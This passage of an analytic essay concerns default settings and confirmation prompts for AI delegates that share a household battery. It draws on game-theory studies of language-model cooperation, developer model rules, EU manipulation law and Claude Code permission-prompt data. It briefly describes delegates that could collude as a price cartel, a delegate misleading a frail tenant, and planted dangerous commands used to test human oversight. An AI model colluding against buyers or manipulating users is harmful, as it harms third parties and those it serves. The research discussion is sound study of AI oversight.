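The calculation assumes that the default changes what people choose but not what they want. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Her choices differ because the season changed her preference, not because she is inconsistent. A default can also change preferences in a social dilemma. If everyone in a building starts with a sharing default, a conditional cooperator there has more generous neighbours and so wants to share more. The calculation would count that household as merely following the default. The manufacturer could reduce the problem by assigning defaults separately to each household within a building, though people may still guess that their neighbours have the same default.

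The two groups must also be alike. They won't be if the manufacturer switches everyone's default in spring, when people need less heating, or lets each landlord choose the default.

Another assumption is that consistent choices reflect real preferences. A household that always overrates tonight's comfort may keep its units under both defaults and so count as a consistent keeper, even if it later regrets both choices.

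Finally, the estimate assumes that nobody defies the default. Suppose 10 percent of households resent being steered and always choose the opposite of their default. They are among both the 45 percent and the 20 percent who went against their defaults, so only 35 percent of households are consistent sharers and 10 percent are consistent keepers. The proportion of consistent households that prefer sharing is then 78 percent instead of 69. Defiers always pull the estimate towards one half, so 69 percent is still a minimum for the consistent group. If the number of defiers is unknown, however, the possible range for the proportion of all households that prefer sharing widens from 45–80 percent to 25–100 percent.

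### What the followers want

Goldin and Reck applied the method to pension enrolment at a large American company. When employees had to opt in, 49.1 percent enrolled, and when they had to opt out, 85.9 percent stayed enrolled. These figures imply that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7 percent of that group preferred to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about the preferences of the other employees.

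| Assumption about employees | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some may defy the default | At least 35% |
| Nobody defies the default | 49% to 86% |
| Also, followers want the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and income | 75% |
| Also, people follow the default because less is at stake for them | 69% |

Demographic groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to enrol, which suggests that followers were less keen on the pension than consistent employees were.

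A manufacturer could learn more about its followers by making the default easier to change for a random half of each group. Suppose that, with a prominent one-tap button, 48 percent of households share under the keeping default and 70 percent share under the sharing default. Consistent households then make up 78 percent instead of 65, and the additional 13 percentage points are 3 points of sharers and 10 of keepers. Only 23 percent of the households that need the button to choose for themselves want to share, compared with 69 percent of those that choose without it. In this example, a manufacturer that assumed followers want what other households want would be wrong about most of the followers who responded to the button.

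### Telling people about the default

Rea writes for Carnegie Mellon University that some critics argue defaults work only because people don't realise they are being influenced. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2017) tested this with hypothetical advance directives. The researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort on some forms and those that favoured prolonging life on others. They explained the default to some participants before they filled in the form and to others afterwards, and then let them revise their answers, but the default still had an effect.

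In the talk *Warning*, Hagmann (2014) reports that the notice told participants they could have received either form, so the ticks were not advice. An implied recommendation therefore can't easily explain the effect that remained. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants may not have thought about them as hard as a patient would.

In a laboratory experiment with real contributions to cutting carbon emissions, a default raised contributions. Telling people about the default's possible influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. That result doesn't rule out a modest difference, and some researchers dispute the general conclusion that telling people about a default leaves its effect unchanged.

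The disclosure "we chose this number at random" takes only a moment to read, and it keeps a household from mistaking the default for advice. The household may still leave the number alone because it is putting off the decision or treating the number as its starting point, so the manufacturer shouldn't count a disclosed default as consent.

### Making everyone choose

The alternative is to have no default and require an answer. Carroll and colleagues studied a company that did this almost by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only about 5 percent failed to return it. Later employees had to phone to enrol. After three months, 69 percent of those who got the form had enrolled, compared with 41 percent of those who had to phone. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after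 three and a half, so many of the later employees had probably wanted to enrol but put it off. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of replacing the paper form with a phone line.

The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless, since on average they chose savings rates similar to those that later employees reached after 30 months. A reminder alone may have little effect. At another company, 123 employees who hadn't enrolled answered a survey about their retirement savings. Over the next four months, 3.3 percent of them enrolled, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't answer.

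A required choice takes more effort than a default, often at an inconvenient time, and some people don't know enough to make it well. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate, while a default is better when most people want the same thing or know little about the subject. A required choice seems suited to deciding how much to share with the neighbours, since Fischbacher and colleagues found very different types of contributor. A default is probably better for deciding how deeply to discharge the battery. The delegate also needs a fallback for households that never answer, like the company's rule of treating a missing form as a refusal.

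Requiring a choice can also help show what default followers want. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three advance directives, with comfort-oriented care, life-extending care or nothing already ticked. The battery manufacturer could likewise add a third group of test households that start with an empty setting. Suppose 60 percent of this group choose to share. Consistent sharers account for 45 percentage points, so the other 15 must come from the 35 percent who would have followed a default. So about 43 percent of the followers share when they have to decide for themselves. This assumes that an empty setting doesn't change anyone else's choice, and that the followers have enough time to think about theirs.

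## Who should choose the default, and how cooperative should it be?

If the household leaves everything blank, its delegate still has to act on the first evening. When the delegate runs on a language model, its behavior depends partly on the manufacturer's settings and partly on how the model's developer trained it. A manufacturer that doesn't pick a default therefore leaves the choice to the developer, a separate company that probably doesn't know about the battery.

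### What models do without instructions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, groups of seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game between January and March 2025. Each copy had 20 tokens a round, the multiplier was 1.6, and nobody gave the copies a goal. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, but the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 and gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. The researchers blame reasoning for this, but o3-mini doesn't fit that explanation because it gave more at higher reasoning settings. It gave 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although they ran the high setting only once.

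A year later the differences between models were even larger. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in April 2026. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash.

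These figures aren't quite comparable. The larger models, including the four most cooperative, played each game only once per opponent and faced only scripted opponents, whereas the smaller ones also played each other. A model that reciprocates will look more cooperative if its opponents cooperate more. Still, differences in opponents alone can't explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

Models can also cooperate for no good reason. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from different companies in the collective-risk game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used with people. Six players start with 40 units each, and the study varied the risk. When the risk is below 50 percent, the group earns most if nobody contributes. When it is above 50 percent, the group earns most by reaching the target exactly, for instance with 20 units from each player.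 In some games, the prompt also told the model that only its own cash payoff mattered.

| Average contribution | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
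| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, where a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody. A single sentence about the goal nearly stopped two of them from doing this, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. When the researchers asked in separate calls which strategy paid more, three of the models mostly answered correctly but went on contributing as before. Strong risk aversion could explain contributions at 10 percent risk, but not at zero risk.

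The models also responded poorly to partners. When Qwen3-235B played with five scripted players who never contributed, it still gave about 30 of its 40 units, including 12 after the history showed that the group could no longer reach the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the copies. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the other players had given nothing extra to cover the shortfall. Residents of a building who use delegates from two manufacturers to save for a storm could fail in the same way, even if both products passed every test on their own.

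A delegate's cooperation can also depend on how much history it sees and on the language of its prompt. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Copies of each model played 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. With the longer history, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the raw models and by about 11 points in the fully trained ones. In public goods games with a return of 0.4 per unit, as in the battery example, the raw models contributed 57 percent of the time with the longer history and the fully trained ones 31 percent. A manufacturer that gives its delegate a month of logs to make it better informed might therefore make it less cooperative. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) ran games in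 English and Vietnamese and found that the prompt's language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

These numbers will soon be out of date, because developers replace models every few months and none of the studies can be used to predict how the next one will behave. Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games per condition. Most of the models in these experiments are small or cheap, though a manufacturer would probably use such models for thousands of batteries. It would be safer to store the default as an explicit rule that stays the same when the model changes, and to test the delegate alongside other companies' delegates after each update.

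### What developers' rules say about other people

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Its discussion of misaligned goals treats third parties as people who might mislead the assistant, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a website. It also bars the assistant from pursuing goals that nobody gave it, such as enforcing morality.

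Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with people the agent doesn't work for. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing their interests.

That rule would stop a delegate from lying to the neighbours about how much it has stored. It doesn't determine whether the delegate should give 0 units or 20, since a household can contribute nothing without lying about it. OpenAI's rules don't set the amount either. The company that builds the product therefore chooses it, unless the household changes it in the settings.

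### What a cooperative default can do

On the first evening, conditional cooperators don't know what their neighbours will give, and a shared default of 20 gives them a starting point. It can also protect people who have no delegate. In the restaurant example, a diner who books by phone has no setting to change but still finds every table taken.

A less obvious reason to set the default across many buildings is that a manufacturer, which sees results from thousands of them, can notice that households do better when they share, while the residents of any one building can't. Within one building, a household that gives less always earns more than a neighbour who gives more, so people who compare bills and copy the highest earner will tend to copy whoever gives least. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs from their games. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation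 favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave least relative to its partners. At a 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if each group's model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave exactly its fair share.

Generous agents can raise a group's contributions, but others may rely on them to contribute. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents, run by GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a public goods game for ten rounds. Contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round in groups without programmed agents. One agent programmed to always give everything roughly stopped the decline, and two reversed it. But the other agents also gave less relative to what they expected from the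 group. Having played with generous agents also made no detectable difference to what most of them gave in a later single game with strangers.

### Three defaults for the battery

Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between three defaults. The first always gives 20 units. The second gives 20 on the first evening and then matches the average that the other three households gave the evening before. The third gives nothing. The table shows what each household eventually earns per evening if some households switch to giving nothing.

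| Default | Nobody switches | One household switches | Two households switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give 20 | 32 each | 24 for those who stay, 44 for the one who switched | 16 for those who stay, 36 for those who switched |
| Match the others, opening with 20 | 32 each | Falls to 20 each | Falls to 20 each |
| Always give 0 | 20 each | 20 each | 20 each |

Under the first default, anyone who changes their setting can gain 12 units an evening at their neighbours' expense for as long as they like. Under the second, the other three households each give 20 units, then 13.3, then 8.9, and so on towards zero. The household that switched is ahead in total for the first five evenings and behind from the sixth, so switching benefits it only if it is about to move out.

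However, matching protects the building only if the threat of reduced contributions keeps households giving. If one household gives nothing whatever happens, the other three earn 24 each if they keep giving 20, but only 20 each if matching brings their contributions down to zero. Matching also makes the effects of accidents last. If one of four matching delegates loses its connection and gives nothing for one evening, the total drops from 80 to 60 and stays there. Each household then gives 15 units and earns 29 instead of 32, although nobody wanted to give less.

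A model left to its own habits may be even less forgiving. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected, compared with 83.6 and 0.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The two models look very similar until a player defects. But if two delegates with these habits both held back one evening, a pair running Claude would take about 11 evenings on average before either tried sharing again, and a pair running Gemini would take more than five months. These are extrapolations, since the games lasted only ten rounds or so.

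A better reciprocal default might be "give 20 as long as at least two of the other three did so yesterday". One missed evening would then have no lasting effect, and if two households stopped, the others would stop the next day. The rule still lets a single free-rider earn 44 a night. The manufacturer can't work out from the payoffs whether a household would rather put up with that or give up 4 units to end it, because that is a moral preference.

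### Who pays for a cooperative default

Even a default that everyone follows can leave some people worse off. The payoffs assume that a stored unit is worth the same to everybody. Suppose it is worth 2 to a household with poor insulation and a sick relative. Its 20 units are then worth 40 if it keeps them, but it gets only 32 if all four households share everything, so it loses 8 every evening. This household may also have the least time to study a settings page.

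The manufacturer may also have a financial interest in the default. If it keeps 5 percent of what the reserve saves, a default of 20 earns it 6.4 units an evening from this building, while a default of 0 earns it nothing. The default might still be right for the residents, but they would have a hard time telling, and so might the manufacturer's own staff. The manufacturer should at least disclose the fee, and it could let the residents choose the building's default at a meeting when the battery is installed.

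Cooperation within a group can also hurt people outside it. If the four delegates sold surplus electricity to the building next door, they might cooperate by all holding out for a high price, which the buyers would see as a cartel. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being programmed to. A default should therefore specify whom the delegate cooperates with and over what, since a general instruction to be cooperative could also cover collusion.

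### Fair delegates and generous ones

So far the neighbours have all had delegates, but some may manage their share themselves. The best evidence on how they might respond to agents comes from *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, published in April 2026. Its 1,152 participants, mostly university students in China, played ten prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time and an exchange of messages before each game. Some played with agents based on GPT-4. The cooperative agents tried to help their partner, the selfish ones pursued their own interest, and the fair ones balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own.

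Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. The selfish and cooperative agents got less. Some people expected other participants to return the cooperative agents' kindness, while others expected them to exploit it. An unconditional default could divide the people in a building in the same way.

The fair agents also broke their promises to cooperate occasionally, and people cooperated most with agents that did this. Building it into a delegate would be a mistake. The study shows only a correlation, and the researchers found that the fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. A delegate can refuse to be exploited without promising anything first. Neighbours, unlike the students, also meet again the next evening, so they would remember a broken promise.

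People are also more generous to a machine when they know that a person receives its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), Americans chose between a more selfish and a more generous split of money. They chose the generous split about 30 percent of the time when their partner was a person, and 24 percent when it was a machine whose earnings went to another participant. This fell to 14 percent when the instructions didn't mention the machine's earnings, and to 9 percent when nobody received them. A delegate that appears in the building's log as "Unit 3 controller" may therefore get less cooperation than one listed as acting for the family in Flat 3.

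### One setting for every car?

Philosophers and lawyers have already argued over a similar question about driverless cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys of Americans about a car that must either kill its passenger or run over several pedestrians. In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy such cars but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. They rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at a median of 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers warned that the law could lead to more deaths by keeping people in more dangerous, human-driven cars.

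Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) defend a single compulsory setting in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*. They argue that if owners can choose, even those who would like to minimise total harm will protect themselves, because otherwise they bear the risk created by other owners' selfish settings. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone is less safe. A compulsory setting that minimises harm would be in each person's own interest, since nobody knows in advance whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian.

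Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) propose the opposite in *The Ethical Knob*, where the passenger sets a knob that runs from egoistic through impartial to altruistic. They are interested in who is responsible for the result. If the manufacturer programs every car in advance, it has decided who will die. With the knob, the passenger makes that choice, much as a driver does in an emergency today, and can be held responsible for it.

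The two proposals differ mainly on whether responsibility is worth having if it leads everyone to set the knob to selfish. The case for a compulsory setting is strong when the choice could kill strangers, because the pedestrian never agreed to the owner's choice and can't reverse it afterwards. The case also depends on Gogoll and Müller's claim that everybody gains, which is plausible for traffic, where most people are sometimes on foot, but false for the household whose stored units are worth twice as much as its neighbours'.

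On an ordinary evening, a household that gives nothing leaves each neighbour 8 units worse off and can change its mind the next day. People also have good reasons to want different things. An adjustable setting with a reciprocal default therefore seems right, and neighbours can fairly hold a household responsible for changing it. The storm reserve is more like the case of the cars, because one household's shortfall could leave the whole building without power. The residents could agree to a compulsory minimum for those ten days, with an exemption for anyone who needs the power for medical reasons. They are better placed than the manufacturer to impose it, since they would be binding themselves. If buyers dislike compulsion as much as the survey suggests, a manufacturer that imposed it might also sell fewer batteries and so reduce cooperation overall.

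### When a default becomes manipulation

A default becomes manipulative when it works only because people misunderstand it or can't easily change it, not merely because most of them keep it. If the app labels 20 units "recommended for your home" when the manufacturer calculated that number for the building, the label is deceptive. It is also manipulative to let people raise their contribution with one tap but hide the option to lower it behind five screens, or to ask again every Sunday until they agree. A good cause doesn't excuse any of this, because the household still loses its say. Disclosure isn't enough, since people often keep a default even after someone explains it. A manufacturer could instead check whether households still keep the default when they are shown the reason for it and can raise or lower their contribution equally easily.

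European law covers only part of this. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. An app that only controls a battery probably isn't one. Article 25 also exempts most small companies and doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices and data protection, so a household with a complaint would do better to start with ordinary consumer law.

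Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to platforms. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A pre-filled number on a settings page would rarely meet these conditions, and a loss of 12 units an evening is hardly significant harm. A delegate that misled a frail tenant into giving away the power for his heating during a storm might well be illegal.

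The Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gap. The European Commission consulted the public on it in 2025, with manipulative interface design as a main topic, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. If the Act extends the ban on manipulative design to consumer products in general, it could cover a battery app that Article 25 does not.

Neither of the two laws in force specifies how much a manufacturer's delegate should leave for the neighbours. A clearly labelled default of 0 that is easy to change would probably comply with both. But if all four households kept it, the building would lose 48 units every evening compared with full sharing.

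## When should the agent stop and ask?

Any default the manufacturer chooses will be wrong for some households on some evenings, and so will the policies that households write themselves. A delegate can guard against this by sending a confirmation prompt before it acts. But the household's answer may be worse than its policy, and each prompt can make people read the next one less carefully.

### What a question is worth

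Suppose the delegate is about to follow its policy. Let $q$ be the chance that the policy is wrong in this case, meaning that the household wouldn't endorse the action on reflection. If the policy is wrong, $r$ is the chance that the household's answer corrects it. If the policy is right, $e$ is the chance that the answer spoils it, perhaps because someone taps the wrong button or is in a temper. $L$ is the loss from a wrong action, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. On average, asking gains

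$$[\,q\,r-(1-q)\,e\,]\,L-c.$$

If $q = 0.05$, $r = 0.5$, $e = 0.02$, $L = 100$ and $c = 0.5$, asking prevents a loss in 2.5 percent of cases and causes one in 1.9 percent. The difference is worth 0.6 units on average, and subtracting 0.5 for the interruption leaves a gain of 0.1. If $e$ is 0.03 instead, asking causes a loss in 2.85 percent of cases, which is more than it prevents, so higher stakes make asking worse. The average net loss from asking is 0.85 units when $L = 100$ and 4 units when $L = 1000$.

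High stakes alone therefore don't justify a prompt, and doubt about the policy can matter much more. On an ordinary evening a household has only 12 units at stake, but if there is a 30 percent chance that its policy is wrong, asking gains about 1.1 units with the same $r$, $e$ and $c$ as in the first example. That is eleven times the gain from asking when 100 units are at stake and the policy is almost certainly right.

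The formula is simplified in that it uses one $L$ for both kinds of mistake. A household loses 12 units if the agent shares against its wish, but only the neighbours lose units if the agent holds back against its wish, so how bad that second mistake is for the household depends on how much it cares about them. The formula also treats each prompt separately, although people answer differently after they have seen many.

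### Why people stop reading

Phone makers faced this problem years ago, because apps constantly request things like the user's location and contacts. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes the trade-off. People who get too many prompts in harmless situations may learn to approve everything, while people who get too few may worry that the phone is giving away their data. The paper's field study followed 36 people and collected 27 million data points, so a prompt for every access would have been unworkable. Yet at least 80 percent of participants would have liked to block at least one request.

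One compromise is to ask the first time an app requests something and apply the answer from then on. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) object in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* that the first request may come in very different circumstances from later ones. A delegate could make the same mistake. If a household agrees to hold back one evening because it has guests, the delegate shouldn't treat that as permission to hold back whenever it likes.

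Researchers proposed predicting people's answers and asking only when the prediction is uncertain. In their study, 131 people each spent about a month with a phone that recorded their app use and occasionally asked them to make a privacy decision. A model trained on these data correctly predicted 96.8 percent of the participants' decisions and made about a quarter as many errors as asking on first use would have.

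However, the model learned from people's answers, which may not reflect what they would endorse. If someone approves everything without reading it, a model can predict those approvals perfectly and will then approve the same things without asking. A battery delegate would also have far fewer answers to learn from, especially about free-riders, who may appear only a few times a winter.

People heed some warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious websites but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about connections it couldn't verify. A prompt can evidently keep people's attention, but its subject and appearance matter a good deal.

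### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user should also approve 97 percent of the proposed actions if that many are fine.

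A better test is to propose something that nobody should approve. A research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

These testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they risked less than a developer working with their own files. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support a change in its own product, which now checks actions automatically by default on several plans. Still, the decline is consistent with what the phone researchers feared.

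If a household were this inattentive, few prompts would be worth sending. With $q$ at 5 percent and $r$ at 0.17, a question prevents more losses than it causes only if the answer spoils fewer than about one right policy in 112. With $r$ at 0.05, the limit is one in 380. When the delegate proposes to follow its policy, someone who approves everything without looking may do no harm, but the prompt only wastes time because they never correct a wrong policy.

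Routine prompts can therefore cause losses later. Suppose the policy has a 30 percent chance of being wrong on the one evening when 100 units are at stake. If nightly questions have lowered $r$ from 0.17 to 0.05 by then, the household loses an extra 3.6 units on average that evening, on top of the time it spent answering them. A developer should include this expected loss in the cost $c$ of each routine prompt.

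People are much more willing to reject a plan than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting a draft is a normal way to improve it. For the battery, it would be worth testing whether households pay more attention to one question about the coming month than to thirty about single evenings.

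Many users also get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A user who does this when tired of interruptions has set a very broad standing policy, probably without thinking of it as one.

### What experienced users do instead

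Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

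That is plausible, though the figures don't necessarily show individuals changing. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Watching is also harder for some tasks than for others. In a separate sample of actions by customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent of those on highly complex ones. A developer may have the agent's work open on a screen, but hardly anyone will watch a battery app every evening, so a household that switches off its prompts will probably not notice a problem until it next looks at the log.

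Almost all of these data concern software or phone privacy. Software engineering alone accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions in Anthropic's sample. Prompts about coding differ from prompts about sharing a battery because some commands are dangerous whoever runs them. The company's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the planted commands that the testers saw. No such check can determine whether a household wants to keep sharing with a free-rider, since two households can reasonably want opposite things.

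### Asking after a betrayal

In a social dilemma, the agent is most likely to need guidance just after somebody has let the household down. Suppose the neighbours have each given 20 units for weeks, then one gives nothing, and the household's policy doesn't cover this. The policy is now more likely to be wrong, but if the agent asks at that moment, the household will be at its angriest and more likely to give an answer it will regret.

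Suppose $q$ is 0.2, $r$ is 0.5, and anger raises $e$ to 0.15. Asking at once then does more harm than good. If the answer will govern the next 30 evenings, with 360 units at stake, asking at once loses an average of 7.7 units. If waiting a day lowers $e$ to 0.05, asking then gains about 20 units over the remaining 29 evenings. These values are invented, and the advantage of waiting depends on whether a delay improves people's answers.

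Experiments with the ultimatum game show that a delay can change people's decisions, whether or not it improves them. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had students in Maastricht divide €10. Some responders decided as soon as they saw the offer, while others saw it, filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes and then decided. With the delay, the acceptance rate rose from zero to 66 percent for offers of €1 and from 16 to 75 percent for offers of €2. The content of the questionnaire made no detectable difference, whether it covered favourite colours, puzzles or social justice.

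The effect is remarkably large for ten minutes, but there were only 42 responders in each version, and only some of them received such low offers. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment, an online ultimatum game with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer an even split or keep 8 of the 10 units. Responders answered straight away, then got an unexpected chance to change their answer 24 hours later. Some people played for cash, and others for lottery tickets worth the same on average but with a chance of winning €500.

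Among people who played for tickets, refusals of the unequal offer fell from 28 to 21 percent after a day. Among those who played for cash, they fell only slightly, from 43 to 39 percent. Quite a few people switched from refusing to accepting or the reverse, which these averages don't show.

| Paid in | Refused at first, accepted a day later | Accepted at first, refused a day later |
|---|---|---|
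| Lottery tickets | 11 of 31 | 3 of 81 |
| Cash | 9 of 40 | 6 of 54 |

If everyone would, on reflection, endorse accepting the offer, this table gives rough values for the formula. With lottery tickets, the second question corrected 35 percent of the wrong answers and made 4 percent of the right ones wrong. With cash, it corrected 23 percent and made 11 percent wrong. But if refusing an unfair offer is the considered choice, the changes counted here as corrections are mistakes, and the second question did more harm than good in both versions. Grimm and Mengel raise the same difficulty when they ask what the immediate decision shows if the delayed one shows what people really prefer, given that nobody was hurrying them.

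The two experiments may have produced different results partly because the students in Maastricht had not yet answered when the delay began. The online participants had already accepted or refused, and Oechssler and colleagues point out that people can be reluctant to reverse a decision. If so, a delegate should wait until the next day to ask, instead of asking at once and checking later. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the length of the delay and the size of the stakes.

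It isn't clear either that a delay works by letting anger fade. *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) also found fewer refusals after a delay. People who waited reported more satisfaction and less disappointment, but those whose satisfaction had risen were more likely to refuse, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply cooling off. In the investment game, where a second player can reward the first player's trust, the delay had no detectable effect. So after a day's wait, a household might reconsider retaliating but be just as willing to return a favour.

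### Does cooling off lead to more sharing?

Accepting a bad offer in the ultimatum game pays more than refusing it, so a calmer responder who thinks about the payoff will accept. One participant who changed from refusing to accepting explained that the second time "I thought of nothing but myself". But in the battery example, a household that thinks only of itself stops sharing, because it gains 12 units an evening by holding back. A delay could therefore calm an angry household without changing its decision to stop.

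A delay could have the opposite effect on kinds of revenge that do more harm to the person taking it, such as refusing to swap time slots when the swap would help both households. Such refusals are more like those in the ultimatum game. A manufacturer that adds a delay should expect fewer acts of spite, but not necessarily larger contributions.

Being slow to anger is also a strategic disadvantage if others know about it. Given how the responders in Maastricht behaved, a selfish proposer would have earned most by offering €5 to responders who decided at once and only €1 to those who had to wait. If the neighbours know that a delegate always lets its household calm down before responding, they may treat the household worse. The delegate could reduce this risk by following a retaliation rule that the household approved in advance, and delaying only in cases the rule doesn't cover.

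### What should trigger a prompt?

Each common trigger changes a different part of the formula.

| Trigger | What it tells the delegate | Battery example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $L$ is large | The delegate is about to release more than 15 units | It can interrupt a household that is sure of its policy |
| Irreversibility | $L$ is large because nobody can undo the action | It is the last evening before the storm | It ignores small losses that add up |
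| Harm to others | $L$ is large if the household cares about them | Holding back would cost each neighbour 8 units | It applies every evening to a household that gives nothing |
| Unforeseen case | $q$ is large | A neighbour gives nothing for the first time | The delegate has to recognise that the case is new |

Size is the easiest trigger to program but perhaps the least useful by itself, since it doesn't indicate whether the policy is wrong. Irreversibility is usually a better guide to the stakes, because a household that can correct a mistake the next morning loses little by not being asked. Prompts for irreversible actions might also be rare enough for people to read. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, though Claude itself made that judgement. At the same rate, a delegate that makes one decision an evening would ask about three times a year.

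Asking before any action that harms others suits coding better than social dilemmas. A coding agent rarely needs to touch another team's files, so a prompt when it tries to is informative. In the battery game, every unit a household holds back harms its neighbours to some degree, so the agent would need a higher threshold for asking, such as a change from the household's usual contribution or a neighbour who depends on the power for medical reasons.

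The most promising trigger is a case the user did not foresee when setting the policy, because that is when the policy is most likely to be wrong. Claude Code already does something similar when it stops to ask for clarification. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Anthropic's sample of these stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent and cleared up a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

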